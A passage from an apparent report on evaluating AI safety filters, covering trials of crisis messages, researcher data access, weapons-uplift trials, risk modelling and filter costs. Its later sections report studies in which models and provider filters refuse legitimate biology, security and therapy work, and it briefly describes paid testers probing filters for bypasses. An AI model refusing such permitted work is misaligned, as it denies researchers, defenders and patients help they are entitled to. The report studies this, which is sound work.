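A developer should count outcomes for everyone randomised in the trial, including people the classifier flagged by mistake. If a crisis message upsets some of them so much that they attempt suicide, counting those attempts lowers the estimated benefit. Excluding people who were flagged by mistake from the analysis would hide this harm.

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) and *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) warn that scripted replies can hurt people in distress, but neither estimates how often this leads to injury.

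Safety training can also interfere with treatment. In prolonged exposure therapy, patients recall a trauma in detail to learn that they can bear the distress. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) found 274 cases in which models interrupted therapy exercises with clinically inappropriate crisis lines or emergency advice. Google's Gemini accounted for 139 of these and Anthropic's Sonnet for 2, so developers can probably avoid most of them.

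A trial of flagged self-harm messages will miss some of the people a filter harms, so the developer should also follow a random sample of people whose harmless requests the filter blocked, and ask what they did next. Serious injuries in this group are probably rare. By the rule of three, to show that fewer than 1 in 2,500 came to serious harm, the developer would have to follow about 7,500 people and find no cases.

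### Reporting the result

The developer should publish the filter's effect on people alongside the classifier's accuracy. The table shows both for the hypothetical threshold study, using the recall and false positive rate from the first table in this reference for a threshold of 0.6.

| Measure | Result | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | Harmful requests in a test set |
| False positive rate | 0.2% | Harmless requests in a test set |
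| Suicide attempts within a year | 10 fewer per 10,000 people (95% interval 3 to 17 fewer) | Consenting users who scored close to 0.60 |

Another developer could report the same recall and false positive rate and find 10 more attempts per 10,000 people.

Companies should also publish results that show harm or no effect, with confidence intervals. Because researchers published their finding that skills training raised the risk of self-harm, other health systems could avoid the same mistake. If companies publish only their successes, a response that does nothing will eventually look effective, because one in forty trials of it will show a significant benefit by chance.

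A response may still have an effect when a study finds a null result. For REACH VET, the interval estimate at 12 months makes a fall in suicides of more than 6% unlikely, but the estimate at 24 months is compatible with anything from a 32% fall to a 24% rise. A developer that reported only "no significant effect" would hide that difference.

### Privacy and independent access

Developers have an interest in good results, so outsiders need to be able to check those results. In March 2026, the nonprofit Partnership on AI brought together AI companies, clinicians and people who had lived through suicidal crises. Saltz and Leibowicz report that participants broadly agreed it isn't enough for companies to grade their own systems by their own criteria. Participants also wanted a trusted third party to store sensitive conversations and make them available to researchers.

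A body like that could link chatbot and health records without the developer or the hospitals seeing each other's data. The developer would send it coded identities and the response each person received, and hospitals would send any recorded attempts under the same codes. The body would release only totals and omit very small counts, since a single attempt in a small town could identify someone.

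The European Union's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a legal way to get data that the largest platforms keep private. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples of data they can request, including the results of A/B tests (randomised comparisons of two versions of a service), records of changes to moderation systems, and archives of moderated content. Regulators can require researchers to work in a secure environment, and a company can't automatically refuse a request on commercial grounds. But it can object that the data don't exist, so researchers can't use this process to get injury data from a company that never measured injuries.

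The scheme has started slowly. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that national regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. At least one group has since gained access. According to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is using its access to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

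On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to fall under the act's strictest rules, which will apply from January 2027 (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). However, the EU designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is unsettled how far the rules cover its ordinary chat function, which is presumably where most conversations about self-harm take place.

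The Digital Services Act also requires yearly risk assessments and outside audits. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) write that these documents are so long and legalistic that their publication built an AI tool to search them.

In Britain, Ofcom plans to measure how individual changes by companies affect safety, according to State of Life's *Evaluating the wellbeing impacts of the Online Safety Act*. So far, its evidence consists largely of surveys and early assessments. It surveyed children before and after new duties to protect them took effect in July 2025, and 73% of those aged 11 to 17 recalled seeing harmful content within a four-week period (PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*). Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* focuses on the first six months of those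 duties. Because the duties apply across the country, neither the survey nor the report has an obvious comparison group of unaffected British children.

Ofcom has also run accounts with fictional users, including children, according to its *Transparency notice*. Such accounts can record what a platform shows people, but they can't measure whether the content causes harm, because the users aren't real.

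Researchers without a regulator's powers get much less information. 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026) asked platforms about their safety measures, but only five replied, and several large companies said they lacked the resources. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) notes that Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed its CrowdTangle research tool a year later.

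A taskforce of British academics and other experts proposes three ways to restore access to social media data, in a report with Boutopoulou as lead author. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) lists the proposals as clearer rules for collecting public posts, better ways for people to donate their own data, and an independent body with legal powers to manage access to the rest. A 2025 law already lets the government set up a scheme for online safety research, but Boutopoulou expects the new body to take time to set up. Data donation could start sooner. It also suits chatbots well because a user's own record contains both the requests and the replies.

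Outsiders can run some experiments without a company's help. In one that Ofcom reviews, a researcher reported hateful tweets through Twitter's ordinary reporting tool, which made Twitter 66% more likely to delete them. The users who posted them kept posting as much as before, and just as hatefully. The researcher would also have had to track the people targeted in those tweets to find out whether the deletions helped them.

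## How a developer could measure the effect on rare, severe harms

Suicide attempts are common enough to count in a trial, but attacks with biological or chemical weapons are too rare. A company also couldn't give an unfiltered model to a random half of would-be attackers, and people planning an attack wouldn't enrol in a trial. Cyberattacks happen every day, and researchers have counted the simpler kinds, such as the denial-of-service attacks that booter services sell. But attacks that shut down a hospital or a power grid are rare, and the victims usually can't tell whether the attacker used an AI model.

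The developer has to measure earlier steps toward the harm and estimate the rest. It can test whether a filter stops volunteers from completing harmless tasks that resemble parts of an attack, and combine the result with estimates of how many people would attempt a real attack.

### Measuring what the model adds

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains how to run uplift trials that could support a safety decision. It recommends at least three conditions: people using ordinary tools such as search engines, the AI model alone, and people using the model. The AI-only condition shows whether people contribute anything or just pass on the model's answers.

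Their main measure is the uplift ratio, U, which is performance with AI divided by performance without it. If performance means the share of people who succeed, U is the same as the risk ratio used earlier. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody does with it, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. In a small trial the warning could easily be false. If 5% of people can do the task without AI, a control group of ten has a 60% chance of including none of them.

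Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in this field, missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They want trials to have 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would cause concern, and give U = 5 as an example. Using 95% power means replacing 0.84 with 1.64 in the earlier sample-size formula. The table assumes that 5% of people succeed without AI.

| Smallest ratio of concern | Success with AI | People needed per arm | Largest share of successes a filter could prevent |
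|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 77 | 80% |
| 3 | 15% | 227 | 67% |
| 2 | 10% | 713 | 50% |

A fivefold threshold seems too high for a weapon that could kill thousands. A model that tripled the success rate would fall below it, yet would account for two-thirds of the successes. Most published trials couldn't reliably detect even a fivefold effect. Of the nine evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, four gave no sample size and only one released its data. A later laboratory pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was also too small to produce statistically significant results.

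When a trial finds "no significant difference", Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test. The researchers state in advance the largest effect they could tolerate, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. For example, the pooled estimate from Hong and colleagues rules out a fivefold gain on a typical laboratory task, but not a doubling.

Volunteers can't build real weapons, so the result also depends on how well the harmless task stands in for the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring tasks on features such as the expertise, equipment and time they need, and checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. This is sensible, but someone still has to extrapolate from the last safe task to the weapon. Their suggested standards are also loose. In an appendix, they would accept a correlation of 0.25, at which uplift on the stand-in explains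 only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the other task.

### Adding the filter to the trial

Zhang and colleagues gave novices several models with safeguards but didn't randomise the safeguards, and no published uplift trial seems to have done so. The four-arm design below would randomise them. The design is this report's proposal, not Vaccaro and colleagues', and the results are invented.

| Arm | What people can use | Share who complete the task |
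|---|---|---|
| Internet only | Search engines and websites, but no AI | 5% |
| Filtered | The internet and the filtered model | 8% |
| Unfiltered | The internet and the same model without its filter | 25% |
| Free to switch | The internet, the filtered model and other AI tools | 17% |

The filter's practical effect is the unfiltered rate minus the free-to-switch rate, or 8 percentage points. Subtracting the filtered rate instead gives 17 points, which would be correct only if blocked people had no other AI tool to use. Switching restores 9 of those 17 points, a substitution share of 53%. The filter prevents 32% of the successes in the unfiltered arm (8 ÷ 25), compared with the 80% that a perfect filter could prevent if there were no substitutes.

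The 8-point figure depends on other tools adding little for someone who already has the unfiltered model. If they add a lot, the researchers should let people in the unfiltered group use them too. Otherwise the free-to-switch group could do better than the unfiltered group, and the filter would appear to help attackers.

A bigger difficulty is that a good filter should let a harmless task through. The developer would need to train a test version of the filter to treat the stand-in task as forbidden, and check that it blocks that task about as often as the real filter blocks its real targets. Other companies' filters would also allow the harmless task, which would make substitutes look easier to find than they are. To correct for this, specialists could first identify which tools would help with the dangerous subject, and the researchers could limit people in the free-to-switch arm to those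 tools. Volunteers will also give up sooner than a committed attacker, so the researchers should pay a large bonus for success.

Detecting the difference between 25% and 17% with 95% power takes about 665 people in each of four arms, or 2,660 in total. Hong's trial had 153. Righetti, writing for METR (2026), puts the cost of that trial at $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year. Most of the costs were fixed, so adding another model would be straightforward, but adding 2,500 people to a laboratory would be difficult. A developer could run the full design on computer tasks, which many people can do at once, and use the laboratory for a smaller check. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) offers 33 guidelines for running such trials.

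A trial will take longer than the gap between model releases. Righetti suggests running in-depth trials perhaps twice a year and using cheaper tests in between. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from its scores on standard tests, based on how scores and uplift were related in past trials. These predictions would be rough for now because there are so few good trials.

### Crediting the right component

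The four-arm trial tests the safeguards together, but a real system has several layers, and one of them may produce the whole effect. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, examined this problem in AI biology assistants. The model's provider either refused a question or returned a draft answer. The draft then went to an added controller, a second program that could allow it, attach a warning, remove parts or refuse.

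Mahato used 47 matched pairs of questions, each with one benign question and one about a more dangerous target. Selectivity is the share of dangerous questions on which the system intervened minus the share of benign ones. With Claude Opus 4.5, the provider's refusals alone scored +55.3 points. The system scored +55.3 with one controller and +51.1 with another, so the controllers contributed 0.0 and −4.3 points, although both would look useful without the refusal baseline.

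The provider refused all 47 dangerous questions and 21 of the benign ones, so the controllers had no dangerous questions left to catch. One controller did nothing more, and the other intervened on two more benign questions. With a Gemini model whose provider showed no selectivity, the same controllers added 2.1 and 6.4 points, but neither gain was distinguishable from zero.

Mahato describes this as accounting rather than an estimate of cause and effect, because the controllers might have caught some of the 47 if the provider had refused nothing. To find out, a developer has to switch off one layer at a time, as SecureBio could when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra without its classifiers. Mahato chose the controllers to illustrate the method, so the result is weak evidence about the filters that companies use.

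The study's most useful product may be a table of which claims each kind of evidence permits. This is a simplified version.

| Evidence | Result | Strongest claim it permits |
|---|---|---|
| A preset test of whole systems | Two of six combinations passed | Some settings can pass this test |
| Credit divided between layers | Provider +55.3, controllers −4.3 and 0.0 | Both passes reflect one provider's refusals |
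| 104 new pairs of questions | Selectivity was still positive | The systems still separate the two kinds of question in this test set |
| Share of benign questions blocked | Upper bounds of 51.8% and 40.9%, against a limit of 20% | No claim that the systems leave legitimate users adequate access |
| Automated checks of the answers' content | No checking program was reliable enough | No claim that the systems removed dangerous content |
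| Real-world outcomes | Not measured | No claim of lower biological risk |

A developer with evidence only for the upper rows should not make the claims in the lower rows. A four-arm trial would belong just above the last row, because it could show that a filter makes a task harder for people, but not that the filter prevents attacks.

### Chaining the estimates

To get from a harder task to fewer attacks, the developer has to multiply several uncertain numbers:

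**attacks averted per year = attempts × share using the model × uplift × share blocked × (1 − substitution share)**

Uplift here means the percentage-point rise in the chance of success, not the ratio U. The formula is a version of the earlier one for harms averted, limited to people who would really try.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the procedure. Researchers estimate the risk without AI, ask experts how AI would change each input, and then repeatedly draw random values from the experts' ranges to produce a range of possible totals.

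The ranges below are invented. Each runs from the value that implies the least benefit to the one that implies the most.

| Input | Low benefit | Middle | High benefit | Share of total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 0.2 | 2 | 20 | 62% |
| Share using the model | 20% | 40% | 80% | 6% |
| Uplift (percentage points) | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 22% |
| Share blocked | 50% | 67% | 90% | 1% |
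| Substitution share | 90% | 76% | 40% | 9% |

Multiplying the middle values gives 0.0026 attacks averted per year, or one every 380 years. If each range is a 90% interval, the inputs are independent, and their logarithms follow a bell curve, then the 90% interval for the result runs from one attack averted every 7,000 years to one every 20 years, a range of about 350-fold.

The number of attempts contributes most to the uncertainty because its range spans a factor of 100. If the developer knew that number exactly, the 350-fold range would shrink to about 38-fold. Knowing the exact share blocked, which developers put most of their effort into measuring, would shrink it only to about 340-fold.

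Other inputs could contribute the most uncertainty in other fields. Murray and colleagues found that no single factor explained most of the uncertainty in their cyber models, perhaps because there are more past attacks to learn from. But their experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

The middle estimate understates the harm the filter can be expected to prevent. The range extends much further above that estimate than below it, so the average is about 0.013 attacks prevented a year, nearly five times the middle estimate. If a successful attack killed 100,000 people, the filter would save about 1,300 lives a year on average, although in almost every year it would save none.

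### Added time, added cost and expert forecasts

A filter can also reduce risk by using up an attacker's time. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose measuring this directly. The developer pays skilled testers to try to get harmful requests answered, and records how long they take, including time lost to account bans. It then compares the risk with no AI model, with an unfiltered one and with a filtered one.

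Suppose that a novice needs ten weeks with an unfiltered model to have a 20% chance of success, and that dealing with the filter adds six weeks. If 40 of 100 would-be attackers would spend ten weeks on the project but only 15 would spend sixteen, the filter stops 25 of them from reaching that 20% chance, even if every request would eventually have got through.

A developer can measure the testers' hours, but experts must also judge how long an attacker would persist. The added time could also disappear for everyone if one person published a working method. Clymer and colleagues simulated this with example inputs, and the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, which left time to fix the weakness. They acknowledge that there would not be enough time if an attack needed only a few days of help.

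The price of methods for beating the filter is a similar sign. The hypothetical developer in the example offers rewards to people who report weaknesses, and buys methods on the black market when a novice could afford them. A rising price would suggest that the filter is getting harder to beat, although it could also mean that more people want to beat it.

Developers can ask forecasters to estimate the inputs that nobody can measure. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% if governments and companies also took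 certain precautions.

The precautions would therefore remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But they combine stronger safeguards on AI models, a requirement to keep leading models' weights closed, and a legal duty on DNA-synthesis companies to screen their customers and orders, so the forecast can't show how much of the reduction would come from filters. Keeping weights closed would also make filters more effective, because people would have fewer substitutes for a filtered model.

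The forecasters have erred in both directions. Most of the experts expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. However, forecasters greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices in Hong's laboratory trial. When Parry and colleagues told them the result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen each other's forecasts by then, so the agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy.

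### Are these estimates just guesses?

A sceptic could reasonably call an estimate with a 350-fold range a guess. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They used language models in place of human experts for most of their scenarios, and where they could compare the two, the humans expected much larger increases in risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. In two of the nine scenarios, AI appeared to lower the risk, partly because the language models gave narrower ranges than the ones they started from.

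A developer that refuses to estimate misuse is still guessing, because releasing a model with a strict filter, or with none, means acting on some belief about how many people would misuse it. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing the estimates lets experts see where they disagree. Clymer and colleagues call their own risk model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but still think it is more useful than having no model.

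A developer can make some decisions without the uncertain inputs. To choose between two filters for the same users, it can compare how much each one blocks, because the number of attempts is the same for both. The number of attempts matters when the developer is deciding whether preventing the attacks justifies the burden on everyone else. For that decision, it should publish the full range of its estimates and state which inputs would change its choice.

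### The cost to researchers and defenders

A weapons filter mistakenly blocks many people who work on preventing the harms it targets. Mahato found that the providers of Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 refused 33.1% and 32.0% of legitimate biology questions, while Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini had no such refusals. A controller added afterwards cannot lower those rates, because when the provider refuses, the controller receives no draft answer to release.

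*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 tasks that concealed a biological hazard in an attached file or data. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. The team wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, which makes this a hard test for filters, but the result suggests that the filters respond more to vocabulary than to danger. Most refusals came from the provider's filter rather than the model. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model declined another 4%.

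Blocking more prompts doesn't necessarily protect people better. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put the same 141 biology prompts to 19 models, whose refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was best at separating dangerous prompts from benign ones but ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 was 65% worse than earlier versions at separating the two, and no better at catching the dangerous ones. *BioTIER* (2026), which tested 52 models, concludes that a model can refuse more high-risk requests without refusing more ordinary biology requests.

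Security staff have a similar problem because they use the same vocabulary as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from student teams defending live computer systems in a US competition. The models refused or gave only vague help on 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for hardening systems against attack. Students who said they had authorisation were refused more often than those who didn't (21.8% against 11.6%). These were 2024 models, so the rates may be out of date. One was Llama, an open-weight model, and the study doesn't separate trained refusals from those caused by filters.

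Refusals can do more harm when an AI agent does the work. A person who is refused can ask a colleague, but as Weidener and colleagues point out, a refusal at one step of an automated research process ends the whole process. If a filter delayed by one month a treatment that would save 10,000 lives a year, the delay would cause about 830 deaths. That is a large fraction of the 1,300 lives the filter saves in an average year in the invented estimate above, and more than the 260 implied by the middle values.

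A developer can measure how much filters hinder defensive work much more easily than how much harm they prevent, because defenders and researchers will volunteer. It could randomly assign security teams the filtered or the unfiltered model, under supervision, and count how many weaknesses they fix in a week. It could do the same with vaccine researchers and measure how long they take to finish an analysis. Giving vetted professionals a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos, should make filters less of a hindrance, but a small hospital's only IT technician may never apply for access. The trial should therefore include such technicians as well as staff at large companies.
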